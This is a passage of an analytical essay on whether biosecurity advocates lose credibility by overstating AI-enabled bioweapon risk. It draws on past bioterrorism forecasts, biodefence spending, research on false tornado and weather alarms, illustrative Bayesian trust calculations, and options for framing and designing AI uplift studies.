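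Nobody seems to have been held accountable for the forecast. The commission had finished its work by then, and neither its former members nor Congress appears to have publicly reviewed the forecast. Graham and Talent could also have defended it by pointing out that they had made it conditional on the world failing to act, and that they had written in 2010 that luck might reduce the risk.

A single missed forecast is weaker evidence against a forecaster than it looks. Suppose one person had put the chance of an attack within five years at 60 per cent and another had put it at 10 per cent. Five years without an attack are only 2.25 times as likely if the second person was right. The forecast deserves more criticism for its missing reasoning than for the fact that no attack happened.

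### The 2009 influenza dispute

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009, and governments bought large stocks of vaccine against a virus that turned out milder than many had feared. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators from across the continent, accused the WHO and governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. It also criticized the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret, and suspected that drug companies had influenced the decisions.

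The WHO asked an independent committee to review its response. The committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. But it agreed that the WHO should have named its advisers, and criticised the organisation for lacking a consistent way to describe how severe a pandemic was. Its main conclusion was that the world was ill prepared for a severe pandemic.

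The accusation of overstatement also looks weaker now than it did in 2010, because the death count available to critics then was too low. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but most people who die of influenza are never tested. In 2012 researchers estimated that the virus had killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. That was still far below the worst fears.

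Graham and Talent drew the opposite lesson from the same pandemic. They concluded that the government had been too slow, because the pandemic had peaked before most Americans could get the vaccine.

### What happened to the money

If biodefence had lost support because of these disputes, its budgets should have fallen. Leitenberg's most often quoted estimate is that the American government appropriated $64 billion for biological weapons prevention and defence between the anthrax letters and about 2009. He also gives $57 billion elsewhere, so the figure is approximate. Annual figures vary too, depending on whether they include military spending. The Humanist's *America the Beautiful's Germ Warfare Rash* uses a broad count by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which rises from $1.6 billion in 2001 to $8 billion in 2007. Most other counts are lower.

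| Year | American biodefence spending | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–97 | About $150 million a year | Leitenberg |
| 2001 | $414 million | Leitenberg |
| 2005 | About $7.5 billion | Leitenberg |
| 2007 | $5.2 billion (civilian agencies) | Ross |
| 2007 | $8 billion (broad count) | The Humanist |
| About 2009 | About $7 billion proposed | Leitenberg |

The 2005 figure includes about $2.5 billion that Congress had set aside for Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs over several years. Without that money, spending was roughly level between 2005 and 2007, so the apparent fall is not a sign of lost trust. Four years after Leitenberg's monograph and the microbiologists' letter, the government was still proposing to spend far more than it had before the anthrax letters.

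These figures stop before the 2013 deadline, so they can't show whether the failed forecast did any damage. Spending might also have grown faster without the criticism. And total spending can hold steady while the money goes to the wrong things, which was Leitenberg's main worry about influenza.

What later happened to the people and institutions involved supports the same conclusion as the budgets. Tara O'Toole, who helped create Dark Winter and Atlantic Storm and was one of the people Leitenberg criticised most, became head of science at the Department of Homeland Security in 2009. The research centre she led is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one of the most influential groups campaigning for synthesis screening. In 2014, the year after the deadline passed, former officials from both parties set up the panel that became the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense.

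The record contains plenty of criticism and resentment, some of it from hundreds of working scientists, but no clear case of exaggeration leading to a loss of funding. The anthrax letters may be part of the reason. They had killed five people, and some had gone to members of Congress. An arms control specialist's monograph would not have been enough to persuade those members that the danger was imaginary.

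### How the AI case differs

The biggest difference is that AI is improving quickly. Leitenberg's best evidence was that terrorist groups showed little sign of improving at biology, so a review of their failures could remain a fair guide for years. A study of AI, such as the wet-lab trial of 2025, can go out of date within a year or so. Someone who dismissed AI warnings because the bioterrorism warnings of 2005 did not come true would be relying on a trend that may not continue.

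However, people made much the same argument about biotechnology. Leitenberg traces it to 1986, when Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official, argued that advances in microbiology were making biological weapons a greater threat. Epstein repeated it in 2005. Biotechnology advanced enormously over those decades, but terrorists did not carry out mass-casualty biological attacks. Faster progress in AI may not lead to such attacks either, because attackers need more than better tools.

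Claims about AI are also easier to test than earlier claims about bioterrorism. Leitenberg and his opponents had to argue from a few failed plots and invented scenarios because they couldn't test terrorists' abilities by experiment. Researchers can run a new uplift study whenever a better model appears, so advocates who overstate what AI can do may face contrary evidence within months. It took five years to show that the commission's forecast was wrong.

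They would also face it without the protection that the anthrax letters gave their predecessors, because no publicly known biological attack has depended on AI. Anyone who doubts the warnings can judge them only by the studies and the word of the people giving them.

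## Do failed warnings make people stop listening?

The false-alarm effect is a fall in people's trust in warnings, or in their response to them, after earlier warnings have turned out to be false. Researchers have looked for it in studies involving electric shocks, tornadoes and icy roads. They have found it in some settings, but it is smaller and less consistent than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

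In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described a series of laboratory experiments on whether false alarms make people take later warnings less seriously. A false alarm was a threatened shock that never came. In one version, three successive warnings marked the approach of the shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz looked for the effect in both fear and behaviour, and found it fairly strong and reliable. But it may be easier to find in a laboratory than in ordinary life, because an intense threat there leaves less room for differences in personality.

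Outside the laboratory, people may hesitate at a warning rather than ignore it altogether. Nautilus, a science magazine, interviewed a resident of Carnation, a town in Washington State where an emergency siren had repeatedly gone off by mistake. "I just don't trust it anymore," she said. If it sounded again, she said, she would panic but then wait to find out whether the danger was real.

### Tornado warnings

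About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so any effect on behaviour should be visible there. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States between 1986 and 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one standard deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries. Longer advance warning reduced deaths by a similar amount. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties simply by changing how readily it issued warnings.

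Studies that count casualties do not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 households by telephone within weeks of 17 weather events. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have acted. They estimated that a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher cut the odds of taking shelter, rather than doing nothing, by nearly 40 per cent.

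But the same people had little idea how often warnings failed. About 65 per cent rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of all warnings were false. After Trainor and colleagues allowed for other factors, the true rate did not predict people's impressions of it. Nor did those impressions predict what people did. It would be odd for people to react to a failure rate they had not noticed. False alarms may affect people who don't keep count of them, but counties with many false alarms may also differ in ways the survey missed. Only 11 per cent of the sampled households took part.

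A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, and a county's record of false tornado alarms did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. About 30 per cent of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. Few lived anywhere with reliable warnings, so the study can't show how people who are used to accurate warnings would react if the warnings became less accurate.

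Other surveys also disagree about whether people who perceive more false alarms respond less to warnings. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. For *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* (2025), Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi asked 419 residents in Japan what they had actually done during a tropical storm. Those who believed false alarms were frequent had not behaved significantly differently from the others, though the sample was fairly small.

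### An experiment with icy roads

A game lets researchers randomly assign people to unreliable warnings, which they can't do with real tornado warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide, on each of 60 imaginary nights, whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000. For some students, a computer aid recommended salting when the chance of a freeze was only 10 per cent, which produced many false alarms. For others, it recommended salting only when the chance reached 20, 30 or 40 per cent.

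LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), a doctoral thesis that analyses results from 354 participants, gives the fullest account. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 6. The compliance score compares the choices of people who had advice with those of students who had none, so 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

| Aid recommends salting at | Recommendations that were false alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Average trust | Compliance score |
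|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

People trusted the aids more when false alarms were rarer. The gap in trust between the top and bottom rows is a little under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. But the aid that was most cautious about warning had no influence on what people did, probably because it missed 11 of the 18 freezes. A forecaster who withholds warnings to protect a reputation can therefore lose influence by missing real events.

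Cutting false alarms slightly, from 64 to 60 per cent, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Telling people the probability of a freeze worked better. With the aid set at 20 per cent, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and trust from 2.42 to 2.83, although the difference in trust fell just short of significance. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study of a similar game, found that false alarms did more damage to flat recommendations to act, because these conveyed false certainty.

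The aid gave false alarms more than half the time in every group, so the experiment can't show how much a first failure hurts the credibility of a warner with a good record. An earlier experiment in LeClerc's thesis gives a hint. Participants followed the aid for an average of three nights before abandoning it. When a run of poor forecasts came first, trust did not recover after the forecasts improved.

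### Tiredness is not disbelief

People can also stop responding to warnings they still believe. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study how people responded to more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. Ukrainians took shelter quickly at first, but their response weakened as the war went on. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that learning about the alerts' accuracy could not explain the decline. The researchers attributed it to fatigue. The decline was reversible, since people responded much more strongly on days when the government made special announcements about the war, according to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning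 systems in Ukraine* (2023).

*Behavioral response to mobile phone evacuation alerts* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the first alerts during wildfires in Chile prompted people to leave immediately and later ones had less effect. By then, though, many people had presumably already left.

If officials now pay less attention to warnings about AI and biological weapons, they may have concluded that the warnings were wrong, or they may have heard them too often. To find out which, researchers would have to use separate survey questions to ask officials whether they believe the warnings and how much attention they pay to them.

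### How much trust should a null result cost?

When a good study fails to find an effect that someone warned about, a sensible listener should trust that person less. How much less depends on how good the study was.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a warner is careful and a 30 per cent chance that the warner is an alarmist. Careful warners' claims are true 70 per cent of the time, and alarmists' claims 20 per cent of the time. A strong study misses a real effect 20 per cent of the time, and a weak study misses one 80 per cent of the time. When there is no effect, either kind of study finds nothing 95 per cent of the time.

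The arithmetic is easier to follow with 10,000 warners who each make one claim:

| | 7,000 careful warners | 3,000 alarmists |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 4,900 | 600 |
| False claims | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| Strong study finds nothing | 980 + 1,995 = 2,975 | 120 + 2,280 = 2,400 |
| Weak study finds nothing | 3,920 + 1,995 = 5,915 | 480 + 2,280 = 2,760 |

In the last two rows, the first number in each sum comes from true claims and the second from false ones. After a null result from a strong study, 2,975 of the 5,375 warners are careful, so trust should fall from 70 to about 55 per cent. After a null result from a weak study, 5,915 of 8,675 are careful, so trust should fall only to about 68 per cent.

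If the listener mistakes the weak study for a strong one, trust in the warner still falls to 55 per cent, a drop of about 15 points when the evidence justifies a loss of only 2. After three weak null results on three unrelated claims, trust should be about 64 per cent, but it will fall to 26 per cent if the listener takes all three studies for strong ones. RAND's 2024 exercise was a weak test of any modest benefit from AI, so people who repeated its result as proof of no risk were encouraging this mistake.

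A strong null result should reduce belief in the claim much more than trust in the person who made it, because careful people are sometimes wrong. The listener should at first think the claim 55 per cent likely to be true, and the null result cuts that to about 20 per cent. If the strong study had found the effect, trust in the warner would have risen to 87 per cent.

The percentages are invented, and real listeners don't reason this neatly. LeClerc's participants did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved, although the arithmetic implies they should have.

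### Can distrust spread to a whole field?

The same method shows how one warner's failure should affect trust in a colleague. Suppose a listener starts out 70 per cent sure that each is careful, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they share the same standards, so that both are careful or both are alarmists. If they don't share standards, whether one is careful is no evidence about the other. If trust in the first warner falls by 15 points, trust in the colleague should fall by half as much, to 62.5 per cent. With only a 10 per cent chance of shared standards, it should fall by 1.5 points. Shared funders and joint letters push a listener's estimate of that chance towards 50 per cent.

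There seems to be little research on whether failed warnings make people stop listening. The closest evidence comes from *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, in which people rated how trustworthy search results were. False results did not reduce trust in accurate ones on the same page, but a banner about the reputation of sources lowered the average rating of accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47. Google's own banner, which said only that the results were changing quickly, had no such effect.

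If this carries over to biosecurity, one overblown claim about AI might do little harm to the claims made alongside it, and a critic who tells people that the whole field is unreliable might do more. But the banner's effect was small, and people judging a page of search results have much less at stake than a legislator who has known the same advocates for years.

Distrust could also extend to people who never gave the warning. In a book on past alarms about technology and health, Mazur lists damage to regulators' credibility among the harms of acting on a false alarm, along with wasted money and needless fear. A health official who spent money because of a warning about AI might have to answer for the spending, even if the warning came from a company.

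### When nothing happens

A correct warning can look false because people took precautions that prevented the disaster. Suppose a real danger has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster within five years, and precautions cut that to 5 per cent. Even though the warning was right, there is then a 95 per cent chance that no disaster happens in that time. Someone who forgets about the precautions will think a correct warning had only a 50 per cent chance of being followed by no disaster, and will count the lack of one too heavily against the warner.

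Programmers, for example, spent years correcting software that could not handle the year 2000 (the millennium bug), and when little went wrong, many people decided that the danger had been imaginary. Advocates can also abuse this reasoning by crediting prevention whenever nothing happens. To check such a claim, researchers need to compare cases with more and less prevention. In Ukraine, the timing of the alerts varied enough for researchers to estimate that the public's response had avoided 35 to 45 per cent of civilian casualties.

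Safeguards on AI models also count as prevention. They may partly explain both the absence of attacks and null results such as RAND's, which came from tests of models with safeguards on.

A warning with no date raises a different problem, because it can't be proved wrong, however long nothing happens. Gopal and colleagues wrote that future models would cross the threshold of danger but did not say when. People could check Amodei's forecast, which gave a period of two to three years. Even a forecast with a date may be hard to check if it is conditional, as Graham and Talent's was.

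Waiting to see whether a rare event happens is a poor way to test a warning about it. In Luca Righetti's model, the yearly chance of a certain kind of deliberate epidemic was 0.15 per cent, or about 1 per cent if AI became capable enough. Ten years without one would be 98.5 per cent likely at the lower figure and 90 per cent likely at the higher one. It would take about 80 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by two to one. Few listeners will wait that long. They are more likely to set their own informal deadline and lose interest when it passes. Someone who gave a warning without a date will then have trouble persuading them that their deadline was wrong.

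### From storms to catastrophes

The weather research gives good reason to expect that failed warnings reduce trust somewhat, but it is a poor guide to how much trust biosecurity would lose. A tornado warning comes true or fails within hours, and people in the salting game got 60 results in one sitting. Warnings about technology can take far longer to judge, and Mazur relied on 30 to 50 years of hindsight. Tornado forecasters are also right about a quarter of the time, which reminds people why the warnings exist. Warnings about AI and biological weapons have had no comparable success, although they also haven't made people take shelter unnecessarily.

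The listeners also differ. A household decides whether to go to the basement for half an hour, while legislators decide how to spend public money and hear from people who want it for something else. Legislators may also start with less trust. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters more thought false alarms were rarer, whatever the true rate. Someone who already suspects AI companies of hype may likewise take any null result as confirmation.

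*Cry Wolf* distinguishes "naive" dangers, such as tornadoes, from "cynical" ones, such as terrorists, who can react to what people believe. False alarms are especially useful to an enemy who can wait until the defenders relax.

People can also underreact to low probabilities. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, people who saw the chance of a freeze made better decisions overall. But when that chance was around 20 per cent, they salted the roads less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast, even though salting was worth the money. Adding explicit advice to the probability largely solved this. People may dismiss a danger with a 1 per cent yearly chance even more easily, and road-salting experiments can't show whether advice would be enough to prevent that.

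The finding that people care why a warning failed probably does carry over to warnings about AI. Asked what a false alarm was, 41 per cent of Trainor's respondents described a reasonable warning that did not come true. Another 35 per cent described a warning given without good cause, and a few accused forecasters of lying. These definitions did not predict who took shelter, but they suggest that many people distinguish an honest mistake from hype. In Japan, most of the 997 people surveyed for *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* counted a flood warning as correct if the river had reached a hazardous level, even without a flood. They could see how close the danger had come, but people who hear that AI might help someone make a virus have no similar way to judge how close that danger is.

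## Should biosecurity advocates rely on AI claims at all?

Advocates can make AI central to their case, leave it out, or mention it as one uncertain reason among several. The best choice depends partly on how much AI will help people cause biological harm, and when, which nobody yet knows.

### Leading with AI

On 6 August 2026, researchers reported in *Science* that AI models had designed new, working viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, not people. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, the biosecurity specialist Guerra (2026) still took the result as a reason to act immediately, before the capability becomes "undeniably advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective". Proof of the danger might come as a pandemic, when it would be too late to build defences. Guerra adds that past attackers mostly used substances such as anthrax and ricin, which do not spread from person to person the way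 a designed virus might.

The tools are also improving quickly. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) estimates that about one in a thousand computer-designed proteins worked as intended in 2022, compared with about half in 2025. Small teams can therefore attempt work that only large teams could take on before.

Even someone who doubts that AI will give much uplift has reason to prepare for it. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts to consider a future in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make a live virus. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25 per cent in that future, or 0.4 per cent if AI companies secured their models and the law required synthesis screening. The difference is at least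 850 expected deaths a year. Even if that future is only 10 per cent likely, the precautions would save at least 85 lives a year on average.

AI also attracts attention, which advocates can use to win protections that last after the attention fades. Guerra asks for mandatory screening, limits on access to sensitive virus data, and earlier detection of outbreaks and a faster response to them. Detection and response would be useful against natural diseases even if the AI danger never materialized. In June 2026, within weeks of the open letter on screening, the Office of Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) cited it when writing to the White House science office to warn that malicious actors could use advances in AI to develop biological weapons.

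The weakness of this strategy is that the headline is stronger than the evidence. Guerra acknowledges that AI models cannot yet design viruses that infect people, and that the *Science* experiment required elite scientists and well-equipped laboratories. A month later, Kaelber wrote that AI tools "cannot invent novel viruses from whole cloth". The two may mean different things by "novel", but a legislator who reads both could easily conclude that someone is exaggerating.

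Invented scenarios carry a similar risk. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* describes an exercise at the Munich Security Conference in which extremists use AI to engineer a virus that kills 60 million people. NTI calls this "a plausible near-term risk". The death toll was an assumption written into the scenario, as the infection rate was in Dark Winter.

### Arguing as if uplift were zero

David Manheim said that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis, a researcher at CSET, agreed, telling Transformer that closing basic gaps in biosecurity is "where we'd get the most bang for our buck". Advocates who followed this reasoning could make a complete case for pandemic prevention without mentioning AI. Neither Manheim nor Batalis proposed keeping quiet about AI, though, and Manheim called the uncertainty about how soon someone could engineer a far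 worse pathogen "very, very worrying".

A case for biosecurity that leaves out AI would rest on events that have already happened. Chatbots played no part in COVID or the anthrax letters, so no uplift study can weaken them as reasons to prepare. Forecasters seem to agree that most of the danger does not depend on how much a chatbot helps a novice. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked specialists and superforecasters for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, then asked again after showing them the null result of the wet-lab trial. The median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. Some of the remaining 0.2 per cent presumably reflects the risk from AI that does not exist yet, and the question also covered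 laboratory accidents.

The main argument against leaving AI out of the case for biosecurity is the record of earlier efforts. DNA suppliers formed a consortium to screen orders voluntarily in 2009, and specialists had argued for screening even earlier, yet the United States still had no law requiring it when chatbots appeared. But three years of warnings about AI have not produced a law either.

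Advocates who leave AI out also give up their best argument for safeguards on AI models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the fall from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent depended on both secure models and screening.

Biosecurity work that avoids AI can still raise false alarms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) gives the example of BioWatch, an American programme that samples city air for biological agents. Naturally occurring microbes often set it off, and people lost trust in it.

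### One uncertain reason among several

The open letter of June 2026 is an example of the compromise. Its signatories call the evidence on AI mixed and do not base their argument on it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and the full list of names in FAI's copy also includes Nancy Connell, who had said that Open Philanthropy's grants were distorting biosecurity research, and Richard Ebright, who organised the microbiologists' protest of 2005. Neither Connell nor Ebright seems likely to have signed a letter that opened with an AI-made pandemic.

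Kaelber reaches a similar position on scientific grounds. He expects the near-term danger from AI to resemble existing ones, so he would build the defence around the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses and add a few AI-specific measures. Participants at a 2025 Federation of American Scientists meeting described such general defences as "no-regret", because they reduce harm whichever threat arrives.

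But a careful message is easy to ignore. Kaelber himself worries that louder voices will drown out what he calls a "less flashy middle path". Hedges also tend to be lost before a message reaches the public, as they were at the start of Fortune's story on the letter. Signatories who call the evidence mixed also have to explain why Congress should act this session rather than wait for better evidence.

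### Comparing the strategies

A simple model helps show what the choice depends on. Suppose legislators vote on a screening law, and vote once more a few years later if it doesn't pass. By then, studies have shown either large uplift or very little. The law has a 60 per cent chance of passing the second vote if uplift is large, and a 30 per cent chance otherwise. If advocates have lost trust by then, that chance is lower. The numbers are invented for illustration.

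| Uplift | Strategy | Support gained (chance of passing first vote) | Trust lost (points off second vote) | Protection in place (law passes at either vote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Lead with AI | 50% | 0 | 80% |
| Large | Leave AI out | 30% | 20 | 58% |
| Large | AI as one reason | 45% | 0 | 78% |
| Small | Lead with AI | 50% | 20 | 55% |
| Small | Leave AI out | 30% | 0 | 51% |
| Small | AI as one reason | 45% | 5 | 59% |
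| Delayed | Lead with AI | 50% | 20 | 55% |
| Delayed | Leave AI out | 30% | 0 at first, 20 later | 51% |
| Delayed | AI as one reason | 45% | 5 | 59% |

For example, advocates who lead with AI have a 50 per cent chance of winning the first vote on the law. If they lose it and uplift is small, they have only a 10 per cent chance at the second vote, which adds 5 points and brings their total chance of passing the law to 55 per cent.

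A country is equally likely to be protected whether uplift is small or delayed, because legislators cannot tell the two apart at the second vote. But rejecting the law twice has much worse consequences if uplift is delayed, because the country later faces a real danger without the law, and the advocates who never mentioned AI have to explain why.

With these numbers, leading with AI is slightly better if uplift is large, and mentioning AI as one reason is better otherwise. The ranking depends on how much extra support leading with AI brings at the first vote, compared with how much trust it later loses. If leading with AI raised the chance of success at the first vote from 50 to 55 per cent, it would be the best strategy in all three situations. If AI brought no extra support, so that every strategy started at 40 per cent, leaving AI out would be best whenever uplift was small or delayed.

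Nobody has measured either quantity. Both AI companies and their critics supported the open letter, which suggests that a brief, hedged mention of AI can attract most of the support that making AI the headline would. But famous signatories may have drawn the attention regardless of the letter's wording, and nobody circulated a different version for comparison.

The model also covers only one law, and advocates will want other things. Suppose they later make ten separate requests, for things such as vaccines and surveillance. They would get three at a 30 per cent success rate, but only one at 10 per cent. Losing two programmes would easily outweigh a slightly better chance of a screening law. However, a 20-point loss of trust may be far too pessimistic, since neither the bioterrorism warnings of the 2000s nor the AI warnings since 2023 have clearly reduced support for biosecurity. If leading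 with AI lowered trust by only 5 points, it would be the best strategy throughout.

### The cost of dismissing a real danger

People who play down a danger can also lose credibility. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, before the institute published the forecasts.

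The sceptical review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* had a similar problem. It found no immediate risk from the models of 2024, but by April 2025 OpenAI was warning that its models were approaching "high risk", according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In May Anthropic reported that, in its own trial, Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance 2.53-fold at planning how to acquire a weapon. Anyone who had postponed precautions because of the review would have seen the companies' assessments change within a few months.

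Sceptics can fairly answer that forecasters, who have recently underestimated models' knowledge, have also overestimated what novices can do with it. Before the wet-lab trial's results were in, the median virologist in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 40 per cent of novices with AI to finish the core tasks, almost eight times the real figure. Superforecasters did better, at 16 per cent, but still expected AI to double the success rate.

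Wrongly dismissing the danger from AI could do more harm than overstating it. An advocate who overstates it may waste money and lose influence, but an official who wrongly dismisses it may leave a country without defences that take years to build. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make this argument about laboratory skill in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warning that biosecurity professionals may rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience. Kaelber likewise criticises fellow biologists who say AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do.

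This asymmetry is a good reason to take precautions on weak evidence, but not to describe that evidence as strong. An advocate who says, "This probably won't happen soon, but we should pay for protection anyway," will still have been honest if nothing happens.

### Making claims that survive later evidence

Whichever strategy advocates choose, they can word their claims and design their studies so that a disappointing result does less damage. Researchers have already tried most of the ways to do this, and all of them have drawbacks.

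The easiest precaution is to name the model and the date. Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in the title of their wet-lab trial, listed the models, and recorded that participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. When Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better advice, nobody had to retract anything. RAND withheld the names of its two models in 2024, so readers cannot check how they compare with later ones. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting complained that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models built in 2022.

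A claim tied to a specific date soon becomes outdated, though, and advocates have to keep paying for new studies. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants uplift trials that researchers can repeat against meaningful baselines, with the facilities and experts ready before a crisis. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks for the laboratory work and another six months to publish. Naming a model can also be unsafe if the study shows that the model is unusually helpful to attackers.

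Advocates should also say which step of an attack a study measured. An attacker would have to form an intention, develop an idea, turn it into biological data, make something living from the data, test it and release it. Zhang and colleagues studied work at a computer, as their title states. But the last sentence of their abstract says that AI greatly helps novices with "biological tasks previously reserved for trained practitioners", which a reader could easily take to include laboratory work. Accurate claims make duller headlines, and too much detail can be dangerous, because a full list of the steps that AI makes easier would be useful to an attacker.

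Forecasts are easier to check if they include a date and a probability. Parry and colleagues' participants predicted that if someone repeated the wet-lab trial with 2026 models, 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed, rising to 11 per cent in 2030. The median forecaster also said in advance that if a new trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent, they would put the yearly risk of a large outbreak at 0.7 per cent instead of 0.3. Guerra writes only of a "window of opportunity" and doesn't say when it closes, so no later result could show that the warning was wrong. Precise forecasts can embarrass the people who make them, and the virologists in the survey would have felt this more if their names had been attached.

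If researchers register a study in advance, they can't choose the most flattering result afterwards. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the participants started, and their detailed analysis plan later, but before they knew who had been given AI. If OpenAI had publicly named accuracy as its main measure before testing GPT-4, Gary Marcus would have had much less to object to. But researchers can commit to the wrong measure. In the wet-lab trial, so few people finished all three core tasks that the registered outcome revealed little, and the more informative analysis of how far people got came partly from methods chosen afterwards. If a public plan would reveal too much about a sensitive task, researchers could file a dated copy privately and release it with the results.

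Null results are only useful as a check on advocates if researchers publish them, as RAND and Active Site did. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, it said it had tested whether they helped novices but gave no figures. Safety concerns make publishing results harder than in most fields. An advisory board assessed the risks of publishing the wet-lab trial before authorising it, and a finding that AI helped enormously might have been much harder to approve.

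If boards hold back alarming results more often than reassuring ones, the public record will make AI look safer than it is. Suppose five trials find large uplift and five find none, and boards block three of the alarming ones. The public will see large uplift in two trials out of seven, instead of five out of ten. The Federation of American Scientists reports a proposal for two channels, one for public findings and one for sensitive details shared only with selected people. Boards could then release the size of an effect while keeping the method secret, though outsiders would still have to trust the people who had seen the rest.

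Disclosing funders lets readers judge possible conflicts of interest. The money for the wet-lab trial came partly from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, and from Sentinel Bio, whose co-founders later signed the open letter on screening. Hong and colleagues disclosed that both funders had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the design, but had no authority over it. They were right to disclose this, although critics can ask whether the funders influenced publication, since the same board authorised it. The Federation of American Scientists also disclosed that the Future of Life Institute had paid for its meeting, and named the institute employee who wrote one of the background papers. Readers may dismiss sound work because of who paid for it, but they will probably be harsher if they learn about the funding from a journalist.

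The hardest step is to let critics help design a trial. The wet-lab trial's advisory board included specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, but Hong and colleagues do not say whether any of them doubted the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute has gone further in other work, using "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree study a question together. For an uplift trial, sceptics and advocates could agree beforehand on the task, the comparison group and the result that would change their minds. There is some evidence that this would help. After participants in Parry and colleagues' study saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk moved much closer together. But negotiations take time, and the models may change before the two sides agree. Critics would also need to see details that the organisers want to share with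 as few people as possible, and other sceptics may not trust a critic chosen mainly for a security clearance.
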